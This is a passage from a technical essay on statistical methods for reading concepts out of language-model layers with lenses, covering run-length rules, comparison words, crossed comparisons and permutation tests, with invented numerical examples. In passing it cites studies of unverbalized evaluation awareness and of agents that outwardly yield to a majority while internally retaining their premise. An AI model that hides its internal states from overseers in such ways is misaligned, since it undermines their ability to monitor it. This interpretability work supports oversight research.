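Here k is the rank threshold and m is the required run length. The rule combines the top-k cut-offs used in lens studies with a run-length requirement from brain research. It does not come from a published J-lens procedure.

As an invented example, suppose a word has these ranks at ten consecutive layers:

4000, 900, 8, 700, 60, 12, 6, 5, 9, 40.

Suppose a word must rank in the top k = 10 for at least m = 3 layers in a row. Its rank of 8 at layer 3 fails because it ranks 900th at layer 2 and 700th at layer 4. Its ranks of 6, 5 and 9 at layers 7 to 9 pass. Other rules give quite different results for the same word.

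| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Top 10 at layer 5 only | Absent |
| Top 10 at any layer | Present from layer 3 |
| Share of layers in the top 10 | 0.4 |
| Run of top-10 layers ending at the last layer | 0 |
| Number of cells in the top 10 | 4 |
| Sustained rank, k = 10 and m = 3 | Present at layers 7 to 9 |

If the experiment had stopped at layer 6, the rule that accepts any layer would still have counted the word as present because of the single 8.

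### Why three layers are not three observations

If layers were independent, a run of three would be overwhelming evidence. The random example has 4,600 places where a run of three layers could occur, and a particular word would fill any given one with probability (1/15,000)³. The chance of finding such a run anywhere would be about 1 in 700 million.

But layers are far from independent, because the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next, plus an update u:

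h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + u_ℓ.

A word's score at the next layer is therefore

⟨d_{ℓ+1}, h_{ℓ+1}⟩ = ⟨d_{ℓ+1}, h_ℓ⟩ + ⟨d_{ℓ+1}, u_ℓ⟩,

where d_{ℓ+1} is the word's readout vector at that layer. If the word's readout vectors at the two layers are similar, the first term is close to its old score. An accidental match between the state and the readout vector then carries over to the next layer, and continues to do so until an update cancels it or other words overtake it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of the J-lens vectors at every pair of layers and found one long block of similar layers in the middle of the network, so runs there should be especially easy to produce by accident. The lens matrices for all layers also come from the same prompts and the same backward passes, which means that an error caused by an unusual prompt may affect several layers at once.

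Adjacent-layer stability measures how closely neighbouring readouts agree. One version is the share of top-k words that two layers have in common:

overlap = |T_ℓ ∩ T_{ℓ+1}| / k,

where T_ℓ is the set of top-k words at layer ℓ. Suppose the average overlap is 0.8, so that a word in the top ten has an 80% chance of staying there at the next layer. The expected number of three-layer runs in the random example is then

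4,600 × (1/15,000) × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.2,

counting overlapping runs separately. Requiring three layers has reduced the expected number of chance hits from 0.33 to 0.2, and a list of 15 words would still produce about three accidental runs. If the overlap were 0.3, the figure for a single word would fall to about 0.03. The same run length is therefore stronger evidence where neighbouring readouts usually differ.

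Rank correlation, the other obvious way to compare two layers, is nearly useless for this purpose when computed over a whole vocabulary. If the top ten words in a vocabulary of 150,000 swapped places with the next ten and the rest kept their ranks, the top-ten overlap would be zero, but the correlation would differ from 1 by less than one part in a hundred billion. The correlation is more informative when restricted to words near the top of either list.

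A readout can have high overlap across layers without being meaningful. A lens that showed the same commas and spaces at every layer would have perfect overlap, and one that repeated nine of its ten words while the target dropped out would still score 0.9. An overlap score also needs a baseline to be informative. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar measure to compare two runs of a model at the same layer, before and after they disabled the attention heads that best relay J-lens content between positions. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the original top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they disabled randomly chosen heads.

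### Choosing a run length

Brain researchers face much the same problem with time. They average the electrical activity that follows a stimulus, compare two conditions at each moment, and look for stretches of consecutive significant differences. Brain activity changes smoothly, so a chance difference at one moment tends to persist into the next. In 1991, Guthrie and Buchwald proposed simulating random data with the same smoothness to find how long a run can occur by chance.

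*Early differences in auditory processing relate to Autism Spectrum Disorder traits*, a study of infants, illustrates the procedure. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.98 between each sample and the next. They then generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same correlation, number of infants and number of time points, but no real difference between conditions, and ran the same tests on them.

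The number of consecutive significant samples required grows steeply with the correlation between samples. In *Preattentive Processing of Numerical Visual Information*, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.86, and a window of 30 samples required nine in a row. *EEG to Primary Rewards* had a correlation of 0.997 and required 129, or about a second of recording. The studies also used different significance thresholds and recording lengths, so correlation may not explain the whole gap. Still, we can't tell how strict a rule of three consecutive layers is without measuring how similar the layers are.

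For a lens, measuring accidental runs is probably better than simulating them, because the similarity between layers changes with depth and a single correlation can't describe it. A researcher could apply the lens to many matched inputs that lack the concept and record the longest run in each, searching all positions and accepted words to account for the size of the search. They could then choose m so that few of these inputs pass. Suppose that among 200 such inputs, the longest run is under three layers in 150, exactly three in 30, exactly four in 14, and five or more in six. A rule with m = 3 would give a false positive on 25% of inputs, m = 4 on 10%, and m = 5 on 3%.

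The same approach works for counts. *Ragu*, a free program for analysing brain recordings, can use randomised data to calculate thresholds for both the total number of significant time points and the length of an unbroken run of them. The total corresponds to ICR and the run length to a sustained-rank rule, so matched inputs could be used to set a threshold for either.

### Why a run does not date a concept

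The first layer of a concept's run may not be where the concept emerged. Brain researchers often infer the start of an effect from the start of a run. *Syllables are Retrieved before Segments in the Spoken Production of Mandarin Chinese* took the first moment of each sufficiently long run as the start of an effect. By this measure, the effect of a shared syllable started 322 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the effect of a shared rhyme started at 408 milliseconds. The paper also used a second method that defines the starting point differently.

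Sassenhagen and Draschkow, in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data* (2019), criticise claims about an effect's timing that rest on cluster tests, a related family of tests. These tests group neighbouring significant points and check whether the whole group is larger than expected by chance. They can show that two conditions differ, but they don't test when the difference began or ended. A chance difference just before a real effect can join the same cluster and make the onset look too early, while a weak early effect can fall below the threshold and make the onset look too late.

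The start of a lens run is at least as uncertain. In the invented series, the run starts at layer 7 with k = 10, layer 6 with k = 12 and layer 5 with k = 60. The start also depends on the lens. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. "Present at layers 7 to 9" therefore describes one readout at one threshold, and the model may have represented the concept earlier.

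### Sampled layers and thresholds

Many studies read only some of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues report 25 evenly spaced layers, which places 14 in the middle band. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a band of 35 layers. A run of three covers about a fifth of the first band but less than a tenth of the second, so run lengths are easier to compare across models when researchers also report them as a share of depth. Sampling can also change the result within one model. In the invented series, the odd layers alone give 4000, 8, 60, 6, 9, with a longest run of two, while the even layers give 900, 700, 12, 5, 40, with a longest run of one. Skipping layers also makes changes between them look more abrupt, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that their sampling makes the band's boundaries look sharper than they are.

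The choice of the rank threshold k can determine whether a measure shows any effect. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied AI agents that gave in to a majority and tested whether their internal states still contained the premise they had started with. At k = 10, its main measure was 0.12 for one model and zero for the other three. At k = 500, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.70. When the paper compared ranks directly, without a threshold, the original premise ranked above a control in all four models, by a factor of about 3 to 25. The zeros at k = 10 therefore came from the threshold, though a word at rank 300 is much weaker evidence of a prominent concept than a word at rank 3.

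Gurnee and colleagues reduce this dependence by computing pass@k for a range of k values and reporting the area under the curve of pass@k against log k. For a sustained-rank rule, researchers could show how the result changes with both k and m. If they try four values of each and report only the best result, the word has had 16 chances to pass. Choosing one pair of values on separate data avoids this.

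### Concepts that appear briefly

A strict minimum run length also discards real concepts. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the J-lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then the intermediate result "nine", and then the answer "seven". An intermediate result may be useful only until the next step is complete. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite the word that ranks highest at layer 10.

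*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of a brief rise that probably matters. The researchers told a 28-layer model not to use a particular word and tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. The probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model failed to. A rule that required the probability to stay high until the last layer would miss the peak when the model obeyed.

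A short run of layers can also result from the lens used. In a prompt that briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, "physicists" was in the R-lens's top ten from about layer 6 to layer 17 but never entered the J-lens's top ten in those layers. Failing a persistence rule is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

When a concept appears in only a few layers, checking that its peak repeats across prompts is a better safeguard than requiring a longer run of layers. Separate prompts don't share a residual stream, so a two-layer rise at a similar depth in 40 of 50 prompts, but in few matched control prompts, could be stronger evidence than a six-layer run in a single prompt. The prompts still need to vary, because 50 versions of the same sentence could all produce the same accidental rise.

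### Broad content can last just as long

These rules exclude noise, but a neighbourhood rise can pass them. In the earlier country example, a state that contained only the general idea of a country ranked "France" first if the readout vector for "France" was slightly longer than the others. If that idea remained in the residual stream for 12 layers, "France" could lead the list at all 12 and pass with any m up to 12. Adjacent-layer stability would also be high, because the list would contain mostly the same country names at each layer.

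Broad content may last longer than specific content. In the list experiments, words from lists that shared a category persisted in the readout longer than words from random lists, both at layer 79 and across the middle band. Those experiments measured persistence across token positions, but a category that stays in the residual stream should also keep its words high in the readout across layers. Increasing m could then favour the wrong cases. If a model represented countries in general for ten layers and France in particular for only two of them, a rule with m = 5 could still accept "France", but only because of the general content.

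## Choosing comparison words before looking

A neighbourhood rise can last as long as a specific one, so researchers also need to compare the target with other words, and their choice of words can decide the result. Suppose a study uses the invented country vectors again, all with length one, and accepts "France" if it scores at least 1 point higher than a comparison word. Let the vector for "country" be the shared direction g. Let "French" contain as much of g as "France" does and have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "France".

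| Comparison word | France's margin in the general state 10 g | France's margin in the state 10 d(France) | When the study accepts France |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 8.0 | 10.0 | In both states |
| country | −2.0 | 2.0 | Only when the state contains France |
| Germany | 0 | 3.6 | Only when the state contains France |
| French | 0 | 0.5 | In neither state |

A study that used only "wall" as a comparison word would find France in a state that contains nothing specific to France (a false pass), and one that used "French" would reject France even when the state contained it (a false failure).

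### What each kind of word tests

Comparing a word with its siblings, such as "France" with "Germany", tests whether a rise is specific to that word or shared across its category. This is a demanding test because language models tend to generalise between members of a category. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts about invented entities, whose categories were implicit in the properties they shared. When a model learned a further property of one entity, it also gave that property a fairly high probability for the entity's closest sibling, higher than it gave properties learned from entities in other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties. Most of these results concern output probabilities, but the models' internal vectors for two entities were also more similar the deeper the category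 they shared. A close sibling such as "Belgium" is therefore probably a stricter comparison for "France" than "Mongolia".

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares the J-lens scores of "dog" and "grass" on each patch of an image, then compares "dog" with "cat" as a harder control. Any patch with animal content could score higher for "dog" than for "grass", so only the control tests for dogs in particular.

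The category's name shows how much general content is present, but it's a poor comparison for the target word. In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) played 50 recordings of barking dogs and 50 of other sounds to a 28-layer audio LLM. They read layer 24 just before the model answered. The AUC in the table is the probability that a word scores higher on a random dog recording than on a random recording of another sound, so 0.5 is chance.

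| Word | Relation to the target | Median rank, dog recordings | Median rank, other recordings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | target | 55 | 53,028.5 | 0.937 |
| animal | category name | 1 | 58.5 | 0.786 |
| bark | associate | 964.5 | 19,653.5 | 0.872 |
| vehicle | unrelated | 695 | 31 | 0.166 |

"Animal" ranked far above "dog" even when the recording was of a dog. Requiring the target to rank above its category name would have ruled out "dog", although "dog" separated the two sets of recordings better than "animal" did.

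Wang and colleagues did not report how well "dog" separated dogs from cats, but another of their results sets a lower limit. They told the model to answer "ready" to every recording, and compared 200 recordings of dogs with 200 of cats and 200 of other sounds. The AUC for "dog" was 0.873. Because cats made up half of the comparison group, this figure is the average of the AUC against cats and the AUC against the other sounds. The AUC against the other sounds can't exceed 1, so the AUC against cats was at least 0.746, which general animal content can't explain. However, the dog and cat recordings came from different collections, so differences in recording conditions may have contributed.

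Associated words, such as "Paris" for "France" or "bark" for "dog", test whether the state contains a broader topic. They often rise when the concept is present, so a rise in "Paris" is not evidence against France. But if "Paris" rises as much as "France" on the France prompts, the state may represent the city or French culture instead.

The most useful comparison for a concept at one end of a scale is usually its opposite. If "dangerous" and "safe" rise together, the model may be representing the question of whether something is safe, but not yet an answer.

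Comparing the concept with unrelated words of similar frequency tests whether common words have risen in general. *Gathered, Not Admitted* made this comparison when the hidden concept was the language of a passage. It used a prompt that applied a rule to a value given in the text, and a control question in the same format. The concept's average percentile rank was 0.0387 higher with the first prompt, but its lead over the frequency-matched words was 1.26 lower, a drop that the rank alone would not have shown.

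An unrelated word should have no connection with the control inputs either. "Vehicle" has little to do with dogs, but it ranked 31st on the recordings without dogs, presumably because some of them contained traffic or engines. Subtracting its score from that of "dog" would exaggerate the difference between the two sets, because "vehicle" scores higher on the recordings without dogs, where "dog" scores lower.

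### Words that count as the target

Synonyms, inflections and translations should rise with the target, so they belong in the same group. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the logit-lens probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) accepts the first token of any valid answer on tasks with several right answers, such as naming a synonym.

Grouping words gives the target an advantage unless its siblings have groups too. If ten words for France each have the same probability as the single word "Germany", their combined log-probability is higher by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. That would pass the threshold in the first table even though no single word for France is more probable than "Germany". Each sibling needs a group of the same size and kind. If "French" and "Frankreich" count for France, "German" and "Deutschland" should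 count for Germany.

### Why the choices come first

Suppose a state contains only the general idea of a country, and noise ranks France and ten other country names in random order. France ranks above one of the others chosen beforehand half of the time, and above all ten with probability 1/11, or about 9%. A researcher who chooses the comparison country after seeing the ranking can find one below France unless France comes last, so the comparison succeeds about 91% of the time. If the researcher also chooses the target after seeing the ranking, the comparison always succeeds, because some country has to come first.

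The same freedom makes it easy to explain any result. In the citrus example, a reader who saw "orange" above "lemon" could say that orange is the most typical citrus fruit, but could also have explained the opposite order by saying that lemon is the most distinctive, so the readout doesn't test either explanation.

The word list can change a result considerably even when nobody is trying to get a particular answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, two word readouts from the same lens had median AUCs of 0.531 (close to chance) and 0.717. Choosing the better list on the test data would make the lens look more reliable than it is.

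Layers, positions and thresholds also need to be chosen before looking, because each one left open gives the target more chances to pass. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* chose a band of layers for each model before looking at any target's rank, using the geometry of the model's readout vectors and readouts on separate text. The band was layers 4 to 29 of 32 for one Llama model and 34 to 75 of 80 for a larger one. Using the same relative depths for both models would have wrongly included or excluded about a third of the network, so it was reasonable to choose a band for each model, but that choice had to be based on data other than the targets' ranks.

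### Control tasks and language pairs

Researchers met a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers that they train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. A probe may score well because the vectors encode the property, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it could solve only by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They called the difference between the accuracies selectivity:

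selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On vectors from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on real parts of speech, but the control showed that the second could also memorise most of the random ones. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, because the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy but the second gave higher selectivity.

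*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make an unnatural control. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation, which is not the best strategy for real language. This is a good argument for controls that resemble the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that is closer to its real task. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state will succeed, and states from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

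The J-lens has no labels to memorise, so lens studies need a different control from random labels. They need a comparison word that matches the target word in everything that could raise its score, except the concept itself.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) fixed the comparison words for each prompt to test whether Llama 2 models pass through English when they work in other languages. In one type of prompt, the model had to translate a French word such as "fleur" into Chinese, and the researchers used the logit lens to track the correct Chinese character and the English word "flower". They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. For German, French and Russian, they dropped words that began with the same token as the English version, because that token could count for either language.

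Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word dominated the last five layers. A researcher who tracked only the Chinese word would have concluded that the concept appeared later than it did, which is a good reason to group translations with the target. Wendler and colleagues had to separate them because they were studying language, so their comparison doesn't show that "flower" was more probable than "tree" or "leaf".

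### The crossed comparison

A sibling chosen in advance doesn't remove the false lead of 0.4 points that France has in the general state when its readout vector is 5% longer than the others. A crossed comparison does, by reading both words on two sets of prompts. Let P_F be prompts that call for France and P_G similar prompts that call for Germany, and let s_F(P_G) be the average score of "France" on the Germany prompts. Then

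D = [s_F(P_F) − s_F(P_G)] − [s_G(P_F) − s_G(P_G)].

Each bracket compares a word with itself across the two sets of prompts, so a fixed bonus for that word cancels. Subtracting the second bracket removes any rise that the two words share. D also equals France's margin over Germany on the France prompts minus the same margin on the Germany prompts. The table uses the invented vectors, with the France vector made 5% longer.

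| What the prompts produce | s_F(P_F) | s_F(P_G) | s_G(P_F) | s_G(P_G) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general state for both sets | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| The specific country for both sets | 10.5 | 6.72 | 6.4 | 10 | 7.38 |
| The general state for France prompts, Germany for Germany prompts | 8.4 | 6.72 | 8.0 | 10 | 3.68 |

In the general state, France has a false lead of 0.4 on both sets of prompts, so the lead cancels out of D. When the states contain the specific countries, D is 7.38.

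D can be clearly positive even when the France prompts produce nothing specific to France, as in the last row, because a difference in Germany's representation is enough. France also leads on the France prompts there, by the same false 0.4. A third set of prompts that involve countries in general, without pointing to any one of them, solves this problem. France's margin over Germany on these neutral prompts is 0.4, and subtracting it from the margin on the France prompts gives 3.7 in the second row and 0 in the last.

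The cancellation also requires the two sets of prompts to evoke the category about equally strongly. If the France prompts produced 20 g and the Germany prompts 10 g, D would be 0.4 even without any specific content. This is small next to 7.38, but the error would be larger for a vector with a larger advantage.

The prompts should not print the target's name in only one condition, because the word could then rise simply from having appeared in the text. The prompts in *Gathered, Not Admitted* contained a table of rules such as "Spanish → 7", which names the language the lens is supposed to find. The experiments normally used the same table in every condition. When the tables were deliberately made to differ between conditions, the main effect grew by 26%.

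### More than two concepts

With more countries, researchers can put the average scores in a square table, with a row for each set of prompts and a column for each country's word. The diagonal holds the matching pairs, such as the score of "Spain" on the Spain prompts. A simple summary is

T = average of the diagonal − average of all other entries.

A bonus for one word adds equally to both averages, and so does a set of prompts that raises every country's score. For two countries, T is half of D.

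A permutation test estimates how large T could be by chance. Researchers shuffle which word belongs to which set of prompts and recalculate T each time. If r of R random shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(R + 1),

the formula that *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses for its word labels. Two countries allow only two assignments, so the test is useless for them. Five allow 120, which makes a p-value of about 0.008 possible.

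Researchers have to shuffle words only within categories. Suppose that the table covers ten European and ten African countries, and that the model represents only the continent. Every European word then scores highly on every European prompt. The diagonal still averages higher than the other entries, because those include all the mismatched continents. Only one in 184,756 shuffles keeps every word on its own continent, so the result of an unrestricted test would look like overwhelming evidence that the model represents specific countries. If researchers shuffle only within continents, T never changes and p is 1, which removes the false result. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* uses the same principle to control for word length, shuffling category labels only among words of similar length.

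T describes the countries as a group, and a few well-represented countries could account for its value. To test a claim about France alone, researchers can write matched pairs of prompts, one about France and one about a sibling country, and swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs. Ten pairs allow 1,024 ways to assign the labels.

### Concepts of several tokens

All of these comparisons assume that each concept has its own token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* suggests that this assumption is restrictive. Its benchmark has 2,400 prompts whose hidden concepts take two to four tokens, and more than a third of these concepts are single written words, such as "blackmail".

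One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The model should infer "black hole" on the way to "event horizon", and the J-lens shows "black" at rank 8. Like "photo" in the photoperiodism example, that token isn't enough to identify the concept. If the target is "black hole" and the alternative is "black coffee", a first-token rule gives both the same readout vector, so D is 0 whatever the model represents.

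Letting the model complete the word doesn't solve the problem. Given the right first token and the original prompt, the models produced the full concept in 89.9% of cases. But they could infer "black hole" from the prompt's description, so the completion is weak evidence about the internal state that produced "black".

The paper's method, Concept Lens, derives a direction for the whole phrase. It puts the phrase in a fixed text, reads the model's state over a neutral sentence after it, and subtracts the background typical of that sentence. The researchers tested it on 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, and counted a pair as correct only if each prompt favoured its own concept. The method got 26 pairs right in one of the larger models and 25 in another. The first token alone can't get any right, because it is the same for both concepts in a pair. Averaging the vectors of all the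 tokens reproduced 14 of the 26 and 17 of the 25, so the later tokens held much, but not all, of the information.

The same work includes the published test most similar to the crossed comparison. It used pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of different concepts, and checked whether each internal state favoured its own concept over its partner's. Both states did so in 85.5% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the model. This criterion is stricter than a positive D, because D is the sum of the two margins and here both must be positive.

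These high rates come from a favourable selection. Concept Lens normally has to propose candidate phrases before scoring them, and the researchers kept a pair only if the method had already proposed both targets. That left between 98 and 204 of the 1,200 pairs. They also chose one layer per model because early readouts were clear there. The paired targets shared a question but not necessarily a close category, so many comparisons may have been easier than France against Germany.

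### A joint procedure

The following procedure combines lasting rank, a margin over comparison words and crossed inputs, which come from separate sources. No published lens study appears to use all three in a single rule, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. List the words: a group for the target, a group of the same size for each of several close siblings, the category name, a few associates, and unrelated words of similar frequency.
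2. Write matched prompts for the target and each sibling, neutral prompts about the category, and unrelated prompts. Keep the listed words out of all of them.
3. On separate prompts, choose the layers, the token position, the rank threshold k, the run length m and a minimum difference for each layer. Set them so that few neutral prompts pass.
4. At each layer, record the target's median rank on its own prompts. Calculate D, averaged over the siblings, and the change in the target's margin from neutral prompts to target prompts.
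5. Find the longest run of layers at which the rank and both differences pass together.
6. Swap labels at random between target and sibling prompts, then between target and neutral prompts, and repeat step 5 each time. Few swaps of either kind should give an equally long run.

The tests in step 5 have to pass at the same layers, so a reading can't pass if its persistence comes from general content and the target leads the comparison words only briefly.

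The next table shows four invented cases over six layers, all with k = 10, m = 3 and a minimum difference of 1. It gives the smaller of the two differences from step 4. The specific case is assumed to pass step 6 as well.

| Target's rank, layers 1 to 6 | Smaller difference, layers 1 to 6 | Layers that pass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 9, 5, 3, 4, 60 | 0.2, 1.4, 2.9, 3.7, 3.1, 0.6 | 2 to 5 | Specific |
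| 300, 9, 5, 3, 4, 60 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | None | Neighbourhood only |
| 300, 9, 5, 3, 4, 60 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.5, 1.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 3 and 4 | Unstable |
| 4000, 900, 700, 450, 800, 3000 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | None | Absent |

The first three cases have identical ranks, so a sustained-rank rule would accept them all.

The verdict "neighbourhood only" requires the siblings to rise as well. If the target ranks just as highly on the unrelated prompts, it is probably a hub word, and the verdict should be "absent" because its rank depends so little on the input. A small study can miss a real difference, so researchers should conclude that only the neighbourhood rose if the whole confidence interval for one of the differences lies below the minimum, and collect more prompts if it doesn't.

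A result is "unstable" if a rank or a difference passes for too few layers in a row, or if a run fails step 6. Some of these results will reflect real but brief concepts, so researchers should check whether the rise returns on new prompts.

"Absent" means only that the target ranked outside the top k. In the audio experiment, "dog" had a median rank of 55 on recordings of dogs, so it would probably count as absent in a study with k = 10. Yet its score separated dogs from other sounds with an AUC of 0.937. A category name and its related words can fill the top of the list while the target carries most of the specific information, so researchers should report the differences at every layer, including those where the rank test fails.

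## Readouts on inputs whose concept is known

Wang and colleagues had to know which recordings contained dogs to discover that the score of "dog" was informative despite its low rank. Several other studies use inputs whose concept is known, but not all of them check whether related words rose too.

### Dog barks in an audio model

The rank and the AUC disagree because a rank compares a word with the rest of the vocabulary on one recording, while the AUC compares the same word's scores on two sets of recordings. If a word counted as present when it ranked in the top 100 at layer 24 of the audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, "animal" would be present in at least half of the dog recordings and at least half of the others. "Dog" would also be present in at least half of the dog recordings, but in at most half of the others, and probably far fewer, because its median rank on those was about 53,000.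 The general word therefore ranks higher, but the specific word is a better guide to which sound the model heard.

The medians can also mislead. The median rank of "bark" was about 20 times better on dog recordings than on the others, while that of "animal" was 58.5 times better. But "bark" had the higher AUC, at 0.872 against 0.786. The AUC depends on how far the ranks in the two groups overlap, which can't be determined from the middle of each group alone.

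The accompanying question may partly explain why "animal" and "vehicle" ranked so highly on recordings without dogs. Wang and colleagues don't say which question they used with these 100 recordings, but if it offered animals and vehicles as possible answers, both words could rank highly whatever the model heard.

The paper's larger experiment uses 600 recordings and varies the question. The model had to answer "ready" to every sound, judge whether the sound was loud, count the sound events, or classify the source as dog, cat or other. Only the classification prompt mentioned dogs. The AUC for "bark" was 0.865 with the fixed answer, 0.824 for loudness and 0.957 for classification. The AUC for "dog" rose from 0.873 with the fixed answer to 0.986 for classification. The average gap between the "dog" scores on dog recordings and on the others changed more than the AUC did. It was 1.27 on the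 paper's scale with the fixed answer, about 0.5 for loudness and 3.66 for classification.

The classification result is the highest but the hardest to interpret. The prompt names the concept, and the readout comes from the last token before the answer, so the readout partly reflects the word the model is about to say. With the fixed answer, that word is "ready", so the AUC of 0.873 is better evidence that the model represents the sound's source without being asked to.

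This experiment doesn't isolate dogs from cats, because the comparison group pools the cat recordings with 190 recordings without animals and 10 of other animals. The earlier lower bound of 0.746 on the AUC for "dog" against cats rules out general animal content as the explanation only if dogs and cats evoke that content equally strongly. If barks evoke it more strongly than meows do, "dog" could score higher on barks even if the model represented nothing specific to dogs. The recordings would allow a comparison of "dog" and "cat" scores on both animals, but Wang and colleagues don't report readout scores for "cat".

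The readout shows only roughly when the concept of a dog emerges, which is the question in the paper's title. Wang and colleagues fitted their lens to eight of the model's 28 layers (0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 22 and 24), so it would miss a concept that appeared briefly between two of them. They also fitted it on 1,000 text prompts and applied it to audio without refitting. To check that it transferred, they compared the lens's estimate of the state at layer 26 with the real one. From layer 24, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and their top words agreed in 98.5% of cases. The match was worse from earlier layers, so if "dog" is missing there, the lens may have failed to read it. The results at layer 24 are more reliable, and interventions along the dog direction also had their most consistent effects at layers 22 and 24.

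### Instructed thoughts

With text, researchers can set the concept by instruction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the systematic version of the citrus experiment used three kinds of task: thinking of something from a category, working out a sum and counting the characters in a line. In different versions of each task, the model was told to think about the target, told to ignore it, or given no instruction. For categories and sums, a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first in any cell.

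When models were told to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and the share tended to grow with model size. When they were told to ignore it, the rate was much lower but still above the near-zero rate without any instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people think of something more often after being told not to. Stronger prohibitions, such as "Don't think about X", suppressed the target less than the instruction to ignore it.

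The near-zero baseline makes a hub word an unlikely explanation, because a hub word would have appeared without any instruction. But it can't rule out a neighbourhood rise, because the related words are also absent without an instruction. Suppose a sum made the model represent only the general idea of a small number, and one of ten number words ranked first at random in each cell. Over 20 independent cells, the correct answer would rank first at least once in 88% of trials. Neighbouring cells resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but the baseline would still be zero. Counting how often wrong numbers ranked first in the same trials would show whether this was happening.

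The earlier example of 3² − 2, where "nine" appeared before "seven", is better evidence that the model represents specific numbers. If it represented only a general idea of number, there would be no reason to expect those two words in that order. But this is only one example, and a convincing test would change the calculation slightly and check that both words change with it.

For the line-length task, Gurnee and colleagues report precision, the share of first-ranked numbers that are correct. This measure takes rival numbers into account. If "39" ranks first for a line of 40 characters, precision falls, whereas a rule that accepts "40" anywhere in the ranking would not penalize the mistake.

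Two kinds of number appeared beside "forty" in the earlier example of a 40-character line. "39", "41" and "43" are close to 40, as we would expect if the model had only an approximate count. "Thirty" and "fifty" are further away, but they are also round numbers written as words, so their readout vectors may overlap with that of "forty" for reasons unrelated to the length of the line. Because forty is a round number, this line is a poor test of whether the model's count is exact. If the model represented "about forty", "forty" might also rank first for lines of 38 or 43 characters. Testing lines of each length from 36 to 44 characters would show whether the top-ranked number follows the true length or stays at "forty".

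### One text, two questions

Instructions to think about a concept usually name it or describe it. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this in another experiment by giving the model the same short passage after one of two questions. The first question is what word comes next. To answer it well, the model has to be sensitive to some property of the passage, such as its tense, dialect or formality, but doesn't have to name it. The second question is what that property is. The researchers then count the positions in the passage where the property's name is among the top ten J-lens words.

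In one passage, the next word should be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout at any position. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and words for adjectives appeared at three positions. In a passage about past events, "past" never appeared when the model was asked to continue the text, but it did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The model's next words fitted the property in every case, so it must have used some information about the property without the label appearing. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

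The test controls for the passage by using exactly the same words in both conditions at the positions the lens reads, so the passage alone can't explain the difference. Each comparison also uses the same label, so the fixed advantages of a long readout vector or a common word cancel.

The question itself could still raise a whole family of related labels. A question about parts of speech, for example, might have raised "noun" and "verb" along with "adjective". The study's main text reports counts only for the property's own label. The following invented counts show why the related labels matter.

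| Label | Positions in the top ten, if the label is specific | Positions in the top ten, if only grammar has risen |
|---|---|---|
| adjective | 3 | 3 |
| noun | 0 | 3 |
| verb | 0 | 2 |

A count of the published kind would be three in both cases. The model's correct answer doesn't distinguish them either, since the model could have worked out the right label after reading the passage. A crossed version would pair the same question with a second passage that calls for a noun. If the readouts are specific, they should show "noun" instead of "adjective" for that passage.

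### Rivals in the same image

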